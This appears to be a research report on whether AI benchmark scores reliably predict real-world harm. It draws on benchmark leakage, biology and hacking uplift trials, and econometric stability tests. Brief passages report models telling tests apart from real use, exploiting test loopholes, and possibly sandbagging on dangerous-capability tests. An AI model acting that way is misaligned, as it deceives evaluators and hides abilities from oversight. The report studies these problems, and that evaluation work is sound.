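Qin and colleagues also tested four base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. They gave each model a few solved examples and a question from a benchmark, and let it continue writing after its answer. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test set, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced four consecutive programming problems from HumanEval, including a spelling mistake in the original. The researchers counted an example as leaked only if the complete question, any answer options and the reference answer all matched.

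By this measure, ERNIE had leaked 96% of HumanEval, 85% of the science quiz OpenBookQA, 80% of GSM8K and 35% of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The researchers then recalculated each model's average score on 20 benchmarks with every leaked example marked wrong:

| Base model | Share of HumanEval leaked | Average score | Average with leaked examples marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
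| Hy3-preview-Base (Tencent) | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base (Baidu) | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE moves from first place to last, but its loss of 16.6 points is not an estimate of benchmark-specific gain, because the calculation assumes that the model could not have solved any of the leaked questions by itself. The published figures allow a rough check of that assumption. ERNIE answered 91% of GSM8K problems correctly overall. It solved about 87% of the one-fifth it had not recited and 92% of those it had. On OpenBookQA, the corresponding figures are 97% and 99%.

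If the GSM8K problems that the model did not recite were new to it and as hard as the rest, the leak added only about 5 points to that score. But the method finds only examples that a model writes out in full, so the model may have seen the other problems too. In that case, the leak could have added much more than 5 points, and these data don't show how much.

There is less evidence that benchleaking is accelerating, as the title claims, than that the leaks occurred. The four base models come from different companies, so comparing them does not show a trend over time. Only Kimi K3 and K3.1 allow a comparison between an older and a newer model from the same developer.

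### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the age of the tests. The four benchmarks that ERNIE recited most were released between 2018 and 2023, and their questions and answers have been public for years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes tests from before 2024 in its search for gaming, so it would not have picked up such leaks. Some of the tests it includes have private questions, which developers cannot easily train on.

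Developers differ too. GSM1k suggested that the strongest models of 2024 had gained little from memorising GSM8K, while the clearest recent cases of memorisation are Chinese models with public weights. These cases do not show that only these developers have a problem, because outsiders need access to a base model to let it keep writing past its answer, and the leading American companies generally keep theirs private. OpenAI's account of SWE-bench Verified, which covered models from three of those companies, also found leaks.

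The data in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also end in 2025, before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in 2026. The statistical studies average over many models, so one heavily trained model hardly affects the result. A search for recited questions can identify that model but not the effect on its score. The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because benchmark-specific gain may have been modest on average for newer tests and large for a few models or older tests. In that case, a forecaster still could not safely ignore it, because unequal gains flatten the relation between score and harm even when the average gain is small.

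All of these studies compare tests with other tests. If a targeted benchmark and a fresh one both reward skill at answering exam questions, training in that skill raises both scores and leaves no gap between them. None of the studies looked for models that had deliberately scored too low, which is the greater concern on tests of dangerous abilities.

None of them measured harm either. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score dropped 13 points on altered coding tasks, so it might help an attacker less than you would predict from its original score. But if most attacks consist of familiar steps, the original score could be the better predictor. Only an uplift trial could show which score better predicts how much the model helps an attacker.

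## How well do benchmark scores predict results outside the test?

A forecaster needs a score and an outcome for the same AI model to check whether scores predict harm, and the same pair for later models to check whether the relation is stable. Researchers have published a number of outcomes, mostly from uplift trials, but very few cover more than one generation of models.

A score can mispredict an outcome for several reasons. Training for the test may have raised the score without adding capability. The test may have lacked the kind of task that matters in use. Or users, tools or safeguards may have changed, so that an equally capable model now does more or less harm. Only training for the test produces benchmark-specific gain, but the other causes are easy to mistake for it because they can also leave a model with a high score and a disappointing result.

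A regression fitted to past trials already allows for a constant gap between benchmark scores and results outside the test, so such a gap does not make its forecasts wrong. The forecast fails if scores relate to results differently for the new model than for the old ones, and a single trial cannot show whether they do.

### Virology questions and laboratory work

The evidence is most complete in biology. To answer a question correctly on the Virology Capabilities Test, a model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. According to the evaluation organisation METR (2026), o3 outscored 94% of the virologists.

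In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether people without biological training could use this ability. Ten people with backgrounds such as English or philosophy answered questions from six benchmarks, sometimes with several AI models and sometimes with only the internet. On the virology test, their accuracy was 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, or 5.4 times as high. With AI they scored above the experts' average but well below o3 alone, even though o3 was one of the models they could use.

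Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer tasks. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate across all eight benchmarks. That figure appears to be an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so the ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues call uplift is about 3.4. There was no gain on one benchmark, for which the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper. This probably left the AI models with less to add.

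These results are for people using models, but they are still benchmark scores. If a model had memorised a test's answers, its users would also do better on that test, so this kind of experiment cannot show whether a gain is specific to the benchmark.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They chose these models for their scores on biology benchmarks, including the virology test, and ran them without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants had eight weeks for five tasks, three of which formed a core sequence that stands in for building a virus from its genetic code.

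Of the 77 participants with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) without it. The uplift, or ratio of these two rates, was 0.79, although the models had scored about twice as high as experts on the virology test.

Only nine people finished, so the trial can't measure the size of the effect precisely. The 95% interval for the uplift runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. On one of the core tasks, growing cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated an uplift of about 1.4 for a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Even the top of that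 interval is about half the uplift novices had on the virology questions.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. If so, the virology test would be an unrepresentative measure of how much AI helps people in the laboratory. The trial supports this conclusion, because participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. The benchmark also differs from how novices use AI. Experts wrote its questions in precise technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to notice a wrong answer.

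The users also affected the results. Two fifths of the participants with AI never uploaded an image, though the models could have used photographs to identify what had gone wrong. But better habits might not have helped much, because participants who used AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to analyze this way.

The researchers had also selected the models for their scores on questions about molecular cloning, yet in the cloning task the models frequently recommended incorrect sequences and materials. This could reflect benchmark-specific gain, since training on similar questions could have produced scores that overstated the underlying skill. The difference in format could also explain the result, because the benchmark questions were multiple-choice, whereas participants had to get complete answers from models that had no options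 to choose from. The trial cannot separate these explanations because it did not include a new test in the benchmark's format.

### What forecasters expected of the trial

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the trial's result before it was known. They included biosecurity experts, virologists and generalists with strong forecasting records. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core sequence without AI and 27% with it, which implies a 2.25-fold uplift. METR says the actual result suggests the risk is lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks.

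The virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the observed success rates, with medians of 30% without AI and 40% with it. But the ratio of those medians gives an uplift of 1.3, which is closer to the trial's pooled estimate than the uplift of about 2 implied by the generalists' medians. The virologists may have overestimated novices' ability more than they overestimated the effect of AI. In a regression on uplift, an error in the success rate without AI affects the ratio as much as an error in the success rate with it.

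After seeing the result, participants predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if researchers repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. Researchers have not yet repeated the trial to test these predictions. Trial results can also quickly fall behind benchmark scores. Developers launched four new frontier models during the original trial, and its results appeared about six months after it ended.

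Laboratory success is still several steps away from harm. The forecasters estimated the annual risk of a large outbreak caused by people, accidentally or deliberately. Their median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7% when they imagined a new trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. They therefore associated a fivefold increase in laboratory success with roughly double the risk. No data exist to test this link between laboratory success and outbreaks.

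### Successive Claude models on one task

Anthropic's trials with biologists come closest to a series across model generations. Participants with PhDs have a few days to write a complete plan for reconstructing a virus, either with a Claude model or with only the internet, and graders mark the plans against a fixed list. In Vaccaro and colleagues' table of public studies, the uplift rises from 1.32 with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 1.82 with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 with Claude Opus 4.5.

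This looks like the stable upward relation a forecaster would hope for, but it is hard to judge how much of it is noise because the table gives no sample size for these trials. Sample sizes are missing for four of the table's nine studies, and those four supply seven of the nine published ratios. The other two ratios are 0.94, from 15 teams planning biological attacks, and 1.15, from an OpenAI experiment with 100 people. Neither differs significantly from 1.

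Repeating a measurement can also change the result considerably. An early Anthropic report on Claude Sonnet 3.7 gives a statistically significant uplift of 2.1 for drafting plans to acquire biological weapons. A later report gives the same model an uplift of 1.5, which was not significant, on a task that the table describes in the same words. If both figures refer to the same test, they differ by more than the scores of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the virus task.

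Anthropic also changed the length of its virus trials, from two days for Claude Opus 4 to four days for Claude Opus 4.5. It therefore divided each group's score by that of a control group given the same amount of time. This correction is sensible, but it makes each result depend on two small groups instead of one.

The pattern also depends on how one measures uplift. The published scores and ratios imply that the control groups scored about 0.31, 0.27 and 0.34 out of 1. The three Claude models raised those scores by about 0.10, 0.22 and 0.33, so the gain grew by nearly the same amount with each model. If uplift is instead measured as a ratio to the control group's score, most of the growth came with Claude Opus 4 and little after it. A forecaster extrapolating from the point gains would expect much more from the next model than one extrapolating from the ratios.

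Later reports revised the average score with Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.668 to 0.61. If the control group's score did not change, the uplift would be 1.80, slightly below that of Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic's reports allow a direct comparison of three models' results on the Virology Capabilities Test and in the virus trial. The trial's graders counted critical failures, errors that would each have made the whole plan fail. A plan could have up to 18.

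| Claude model | Virology test | Average critical failures | Participants with AI | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 47.7% | 5.6 | 10 | 4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 48.3% | 6.6 | 10 | 3 |
| Mythos Preview | 57.4% | 4.3 | 12 | 3 |

From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the benchmark score hardly changed, but the plans got worse. Extending a line through those two points would predict about 22 critical failures for Mythos Preview, which is more than a plan can have. Mythos Preview actually had the highest score and the best plans. Across all three models, higher scores tended to go with better plans, but three models are too few to provide much evidence.

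Chance could easily explain why the group with Opus 4.6 did worse than the group with Opus 4.5. If we assume that failures per plan had a standard deviation of two, the difference between the averages of two groups of ten would have a standard error of about 0.9. A difference of one failure would then be unremarkable, while the improvement of 2.3 from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview would be harder to attribute to chance. The schedule may also have mattered, because all three groups had 16 hours of work but the group with Opus 4.5 could spread it over four days.

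For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported the highest benchmark score among several versions of the model, but ran the trial on one early version with its safeguards removed. Although Anthropic considers the versions similar in ability, choosing the highest score still inflates it somewhat by chance, and the trial result was not selected this way.

In a second biology comparison, a higher benchmark score did not clearly come with better results outside the test. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60.3% on a set of questions about unusual biological engineering, up from 52.4% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic also asked 20 biologists to design new laboratory workflows. Those with a model scored roughly twice as high as those without one, but results with Opus 4.6 did not differ significantly from those with Opus 4.5.

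This pattern would appear if developers trained for the questions, if the trial were too small to detect a modest improvement, or if the questions missed what makes a design creative. Anthropic called the questions a weak proxy and said it was unclear how to translate a score into a threat.

No one tested these plans in a laboratory. Anthropic warned that writing a protocol may correlate poorly with carrying it out, and the trial by Hong and colleagues is a good reason to take that warning seriously.

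### Research benchmarks and research work

Outcomes are easier to observe in software, because AI developers use their own models every day. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on shortened versions of research projects that its staff had worked on. The company had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out a model's being able to replace an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.612, but Anthropic found that it failed a significant number of real research tasks that such a researcher would have found straightforward.

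The threshold was meant to rule an ability out, and a score above it left the question open, so the threshold did not give a false prediction. Staff said that the model struggled to manage a week of work with ordinary ambiguity and to understand which of the organisation's goals mattered most. A shortened project leaves out much of this, so unrepresentative tasks are enough to explain the gap, even if the developer did not train for the test.

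Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members to decide whether the model could replace a junior colleague within three months, given better tools. Eleven thought it unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought it already could. The company then asked the five who had said yes to clarify their answers, and its final count was 0 of 16. Rechecking only the positive answers could lower the count but not raise it, so the first result also matters.

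The same staff estimated that the model made them 30% to 700% more productive, with a median of 100%. These are impressions from people at the company that built the model, and there was no control group. If the range is even partly real, models with the same benchmark score can help different users by very different amounts. A forecaster who estimated the productivity gain from expert users and applied it to novices could make a large error even if the model stayed the same.

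Hong and colleagues point out that randomised trials in software development, education and political persuasion have often given results that one would not have expected from benchmarks. This is consistent with a broader finding by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries. They call leading AI systems' performance "jagged" because the systems excel at some difficult tasks and fail at others that seem simpler. For example, they say the systems are weak at recovering from basic errors in longer workflows.

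Jaggedness makes it risky to infer a model's general ability from a few hard problems, as the experts in SaferAI's studies had to do. A statistical forecast can still be accurate if models stay strong and weak at the same tasks. But developers work on the weaknesses, and this work may give models harmful skills that a benchmark of short tasks does not test.

### Hacking puzzles and real software

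On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, Anthropic reported scores of 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 79% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 93% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also found Opus 4.6 more useful than its predecessor for finding security flaws in real software on a large scale. In a week of testing that included Opus 4.6, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found previously unknown flaws in both open and proprietary software. This evidence supports a positive relation between Cybench scores and real-world results, but there are no matching counts of flaws for the earlier models, so we don't know how much results improve as scores rise.

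Cybench cannot show how the relation continued, because a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, solved every task it was given. A single score can also leave unclear which skill has improved. An attacker usually needs to find a flaw and then exploit it, so a forecast based only on exploitation could overstate the change in harm if a new model were no better at finding flaws.

Later models show that safeguards can keep users from getting a model's full ability. Anthropic released one underlying model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Mythos 5 scored far higher than the older Claude Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing exploits. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on these tests, because it has filters that detect hacking requests and pass them to Opus 4.8. A forecaster who used Mythos 5's score to predict harm from Fable 5 would overestimate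 it, unless attackers found a way around the filters.

Safeguards in biology have changed in a similar way. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, about 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. By contrast, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. A relation between virology scores and uplift found in the 2025 experiment would not hold for ordinary users of Fable 5, even if nobody had trained either generation of models for the test.

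Training can also make general benchmark scores a poor guide to a particular danger, even when no score is inflated. In the newsletter post *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi writes that Claude Opus 5 rivals Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on many general evaluations but is weaker at hacking and dangerous biology, partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. Anthropic also reported that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the hacking tests in its report.

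A forecaster who predicted hacking ability from general scores would therefore overestimate Opus 5's ability. The cause is the opposite of the one behind the untested harmful skill in the score model, because here the developer left out a skill that earlier models had gained along with their general ability. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5's hacking skill probably came from its general capabilities. Models from the same company can therefore have the same general score but pose different dangers. These comparisons are between test results and do not measure how many attacks each model would enable.

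### Persuasion under different conditions

Even without a change in safeguards, the outcome can depend on how people use a model. Suppose a chatbot moves its users' opinions by 10 points in one conversation when it argues openly for a policy, but by only 1 point when it has to argue covertly and wait until the topic comes up. A forecaster who had measured persuasion only in open conversations would predict an effect ten times too large for a covert campaign, even if the model had no benchmark-specific gain.

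### Scores that were too low

Most of the errors described so far would lead a forecaster to expect too much harm, but scores can also understate what people can do with a model. In one of their benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues scored a model's refusal to answer as zero. This is reasonable for measuring what the model does when asked directly, but it underestimates the help available to someone who gets past the refusal. Anthropic avoids the problem in its biology tests by using model versions without safeguards when necessary.

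People can also improve on what a model does alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, novices with AI scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. This comparison is imperfect because a few participants found questions from the exam online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for it early. On most of the other benchmarks in the study, the best model did better alone than with a novice.

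Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more often distinguish between a test and real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. They also find that models exploit loopholes in tests, which would raise scores rather than hide abilities. A forecaster who knew only that both behaviors had become more common could not tell whether to adjust a score up or down.

Human trials have a similar weakness. METR notes that a trial measures a model's ability together with the participants' skill in using it. Many people are slow to learn how to use a model well, and outside developers may take months to build tools that make it more useful. An uplift trial run soon after release can therefore underestimate the harm the same model will enable a year later.

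A forecaster who sees only a model's standard benchmark score can miss an ability the model already has. In a programming test that asks a model to make a piece of code run faster, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved at best a 190-fold speedup with the company's standard tools, but 427-fold with experimental tools. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about 8 hours to achieve a 200-fold speedup and about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold one, so the standard result was just below a day of expert work, while the experimental result was above a full working week.

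## Can the stability of the link be tested with the data that exist?

Super exogeneity implies that the relation between scores and harm stays the same when the process generating the scores changes. To test this, an analyst needs a shift in the marginal model of scores and enough data on harm to see whether the conditional model of harm given scores shifted too. AI developers publish many benchmark scores, and the scores have shifted more than once. But there are currently too few measurements of harm to test whether the conditional model shifted with them.

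In the score model, an increase in capability that raised the average score by 2 also shifted the intercept by 0.8, because the regression slope differed from the parameter of interest. A larger increase would have shifted the intercept further and made the failure of super exogeneity easier to detect.

### An indicator for every observation

Analysts often do not know when the marginal model shifted. Hendry and Santos designed a test that searches for the dates automatically. It uses indicators, variables that equal 1 for a single observation and 0 for all others. The coefficient on an indicator measures how far that observation lies from what the rest of the model predicts. The simplest version of the procedure has four steps:

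1. Fit a model of the explanatory variable alone, for example by predicting it from past values.
2. Add an indicator for every observation in the first half of the data and note which are statistically significant. Then do the same for the second half. The analyst works in blocks because a regression cannot estimate as many indicators as it has observations.
3. Combine the indicators from both halves and keep those that are still significant. They mark the dates of apparent shifts in the marginal model.
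4. Add these indicators to the conditional model and test whether their coefficients are all zero. If the test rejects this, super exogeneity has failed.

With 100 observations and a 1% significance level, the search keeps about one indicator by chance. This does little harm because keeping an indicator has the same effect as leaving out one observation. The search can also find shifts that a check for outliers misses. In one illustration, the average shifts near the middle of the sample, but no observation lies more than two standard deviations from the fitted line. The search still keeps 20 indicators around the shift.

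In simulations, the test rarely rejected super exogeneity when it held, even when the marginal model shifted a lot. Its ability to detect real failures varied more. In one set, the regression slope was 2, the parameter of interest was 1, and the average of the explanatory variable shifted for the last 20 of 100 observations. The test detected the failure 10% of the time when the shift was two standard deviations, 72% when it was three and 99% when it was four. When the analyst knew the date of the shift in advance, the test detected the failure essentially every time, even at two standard deviations. This is encouraging for AI because outsiders often know roughly when a new training method arrived.

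### Money demand in the UK

Hendry and Santos applied their test to about 100 quarters of British data from 1964 to 1989. The conditional model uses total spending, inflation and the interest rate to predict how much money people hold. The marginal models describe those three variables, which moved sharply in the 1970s.

At the 1% level, the search kept ten indicators, including ones for spending in early 1973 and interest rates in 1977. The ten were not jointly significant when the researchers added them to the money equation (F = 1.28). People seem to have kept the same habits in holding money while the economy changed. When the researchers repeated the search at the looser 2.5% level, it kept 37 indicators, and the test just rejected super exogeneity at the 5% level (F = 1.67). The researchers suggest that having few remaining degrees of freedom may partly explain the rejection, and conclude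 that there is minimal evidence against super exogeneity.

The test could have missed a moderate failure because many of the ten indicators were for isolated quarters. In a simulation where 20 of 100 observations shifted by three standard deviations, the search found 53% of the shifted observations when they were consecutive but only 24% when they were spread out.

### Changes that leave the averages alone

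Some very large changes are hard to detect. Hendry and Santos simulated two variables that each depend on the past values of both, and changed the system three quarters of the way through 100 periods. In one experiment they changed every coefficient, moving the intercepts by at least 100 times the standard deviation of the random disturbances, but chose the new values so that the long-run averages stayed the same. A Chow test, a standard test for a break, rejected stability at the 1% level in under 13% of the simulated samples.

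In another experiment, only the intercepts changed, by five standard deviations. This moved the long-run averages by about 6 and 16 standard deviations, and the same test detected the change almost every time, even when it lasted only one period. The results were similar for conditional models.

The meaning of a benchmark score could drift in the hard-to-detect way. Suppose that in the score model some developers train for the benchmark and others hold their scores down, so that benchmark-specific gain averages zero but has a variance of 0.5. The slope then falls from 1.6 to 1.14, and the intercept stays at 0. The old forecasts are now 0.9 too high for an AI model that scores 2 and 0.9 too low for one that scores −2, but they are still right on average, so a forecaster who checked only the average error would miss the change.

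The change in slope would be hard to detect from the scores alone. Their variance would rise from 1.25 to 1.75, and Hendry and Santos calculate that even when the variance doubles, the search has at best about a 25% chance of picking out each affected observation. They suggest re-estimating the model on recent observations alone, which would reveal the new slope once enough data had accumulated. For AI, this would require harm measurements for many models of the latest generation.

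A uniform gain in scores is easier to detect. If training for the benchmark adds a point to every score, average harm falls 1.6 below the forecast, and a test for a shift in the average could detect that difference.

### Reasoning models as a candidate shift

The clearest shift in AI scores came with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast.

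The fourth measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows models only five attempts and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their training on this setting. But the measure covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so an acceleration could have gone unnoticed. The three measures that did accelerate draw mostly on mathematics and programming, areas where developers had tried to improve their models.

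This shift would suit a super exogeneity test because it was large and came from a change in training. But a rejection would be hard to interpret. Developers began to use more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers, at about the same time as they began to let models use more computing power per question. If harm at a given score also changed, either could be the reason.

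The shift also came at different times for different developers. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a forum thread begun in 2024) points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a similar estimate by METR, which considers the cause uncertain. A test with one date for the whole industry would put some of Anthropic's models in the wrong period.

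With enough data on harm, the different dates would help explain why the link changed. If harm at a given score changed in 2024 for OpenAI's models but only in late 2025 for Anthropic's, new training would be a more likely explanation than, say, better defences against attacks, which would affect both companies' models at once.

Even a shift in scores can take time to confirm. The length of the tasks that models can complete, as measured by METR, had been doubling every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, recounts how METR first suggested a speed-up in 2024 from six data points. Data from later models confirmed the change, with a doubling time of about three and a half months.

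### How quickly an acceleration shows up

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used simulations to test how soon its method would detect a sudden doubling in the rate of progress. A typical simulation covered ten years and had 600 AI models and 30 benchmarks, with each model taking a quarter of the benchmarks. The paper estimated capabilities from the scores, fitted a line with one bend to the most capable models, and counted an acceleration as detected if the line became steep enough after the bend.

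With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling within two to three months if all models accelerated. Noise mattered most, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. But in simulations of steady progress, the method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the period observed.

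At that false alarm rate, a single alarm is weak evidence. For example, if the pace of progress doubled in one out of five periods and the method caught every doubling, only about 40% of its alarms would be real. The researchers recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study. On real data, it found a bend in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast, just below the doubling they had set as the threshold. The bend came several months before the first reasoning models.

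False alarms at this stage would be less serious in a super exogeneity test. An analyst who wrongly believes that scores shifted on some date would look for a shift in harm on that date and usually find none, though the test would lose some power. A more serious limitation is that a sudden increase in training for all the benchmarks would also look like an acceleration in capability.

### The faster fall in pretraining loss

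A newer candidate is pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which an AI model learns to predict a very large body of text, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this loss in November 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line with one bend to the data on OpenAI's models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

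The date may partly reflect OpenAI's schedule. In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. The author offers this as the default explanation to beat, not as an established fact.

Pretraining loss is also not a benchmark score. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. Scores can therefore jump while the loss stays the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

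In 2026 the reverse seems to have happened. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR found that loss fell faster than its earlier trend while two indices of capability stayed on theirs. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output. On those indices, the marginal model has not yet shifted, so a test that starts from shifts in scores would have no shift to examine. If the lower loss made models more useful to attackers in ways the indices do not measure, harm at a given score would rise and the test would not detect it.

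Scores may also become less informative about the strongest models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities they track are getting harder to measure.

### How many harm measurements a test needs

The score model gives a rough idea of how much data the second half of the test would take. The numbers here are an illustration. Suppose the intercept shifts by $\delta = 0.8$ and the residual variance of harm, $\sigma^2$, the part that the score does not explain, is 2. An analyst who knows the date of the shift compares average harm before and after it, adjusted for the scores. The number of AI models needed in each period is

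$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 2 \times 7.85}{0.8^2} \approx 49$$

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real shift (the test's power). So the analyst needs at least 49 models with measured harm before the shift and 49 after it.

That number is a minimum because it is calculated as if the slope were known. In the example, the average score is 2 points higher in the second period, so an error in the slope would look like a shift in the intercept. Estimating the slope from the same data raises the requirement to 88 models in each period. The table compares this with other changes.

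| Change in the conditional model | Slope before the change | Models needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept shifts by 0.8 | known | 49 |
| Intercept shifts by 0.8 | estimated | 88 |
| Intercept falls by 1.6, after a uniform gain of 1 point | known | 12 |
| Slope falls from 1.6 to 1.14, averages unchanged | estimated | about 120 |

Published uplift studies fall far short of this. Vaccaro and colleagues found nine uplift ratios, which are spread over four tasks and do not measure the same thing. Even if all nine measured the same kind of harm, with four from before a shift and five from after it, and the slope were known, the chance of detecting a shift of 0.8 would be about 13%. For an 80% chance, the shift would have to be about 2.7. The longest series on one task, Anthropic's virus-planning trials, covers only a handful of Claude models.

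A larger trial, with thousands of participants, would measure one model's uplift precisely, but it would still provide only one observation of how uplift relates to scores. Models with the same score can differ in how much they help an attacker, and only data on more models can average out those differences.

Studies of other outcomes have the same shortage. METR's *February 2026 progress report* describes trials in which AI models from early 2025 slowed down experienced software developers, while later models seemed to speed them up. Later models also have higher scores, so a stable relation could explain this change. With only two generations, a line fits the results perfectly whether or not the relation has changed. METR also reports problems with the trial method.

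Data on software outcomes are easier to collect than data on harm. METR's collection of research notes, *Notes*, includes a March 2026 finding that maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. If METR repeated this study for many older and newer models, it could check whether a given score still predicts the same share of acceptable changes. Another note looks for signs of acceleration in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. These records cover long periods, but an increase in discovered security flaws does not necessarily mean an increase in harm, because defenders discover flaws too.

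### Problems with records of real harm

An analyst could count real incidents instead of running trials, but serious incidents are rare. If incidents occur independently, detecting a doubling in their rate with 80% power takes about 23 incidents before the change and 46 after it. This may be possible for common fraud, but it is not feasible for the worst outcomes. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, and at that rate 23 such epidemics would take more than 7,000 years.

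Reporting delays can create a false break in the link. A company may notice a data theft months after it happens, and may never learn that the attackers used AI. If only half of the incidents involving the newest models are known so far, those models will appear half as harmful, relative to their scores, as they are. Training for the benchmark would produce a similar pattern.

Safeguards also reduce recorded harm. If developers protect their highest-scoring models most heavily, the relation between scores and harm flattens, and a test might correctly find that the conditional model has changed. This would not mean that the scores had become less informative about capability, because an attacker who got around the safeguards or stole the model could still do as much damage as the old relation predicts.

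### The dispute over the Lucas critique

Economists have looked for this kind of instability for decades and seldom found it. The evidence includes the literature search by Ericsson and Irons and a meta-analysis of studies of the Lucas critique, *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000). The meta-analysis attributes the apparent support for the critique to misspecified models and the way they treat expectations, and it finds no support once it discounts models with a questionable specification. A forecaster could reasonably argue from this record that relations between variables are usually more stable than theory suggests, and that the burden of proof is on those who expect a break.

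The reply is that the tests would often have missed a break. In *On the Power of Tests for Superexogeneity and Structural Invariance*, Psaradakis and Sola (1996) simulated direct tests for super exogeneity and tests for whether parameters stay constant over time, and found that both kinds could lack power in interesting classes of models. Lubik and Surico, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, call the Lucas critique "as close to a natural law as seems possible in macroeconomics". They accept that it has surprisingly little empirical support but dispute that this makes it irrelevant in practice.

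Which side is right depends on the kind of break. With a hundred observations and a large shift in averages, Hendry and Santos's test would probably have detected a serious failure, so repeated negative results are evidence against a serious failure. They are much weaker evidence against a modest failure, or against a change in slopes that didn't affect the averages.

For AI, failing to find a shift would be very weak evidence that the link is stable. Suppose a forecaster thinks the intercept is equally likely to have shifted by 0.8 or not to have moved. If a test on the nine uplift ratios, under the generous assumptions above, finds no significant shift, the forecaster's probability of a shift should fall only from 50% to 48%.

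## What makes a forecast more likely to hold?

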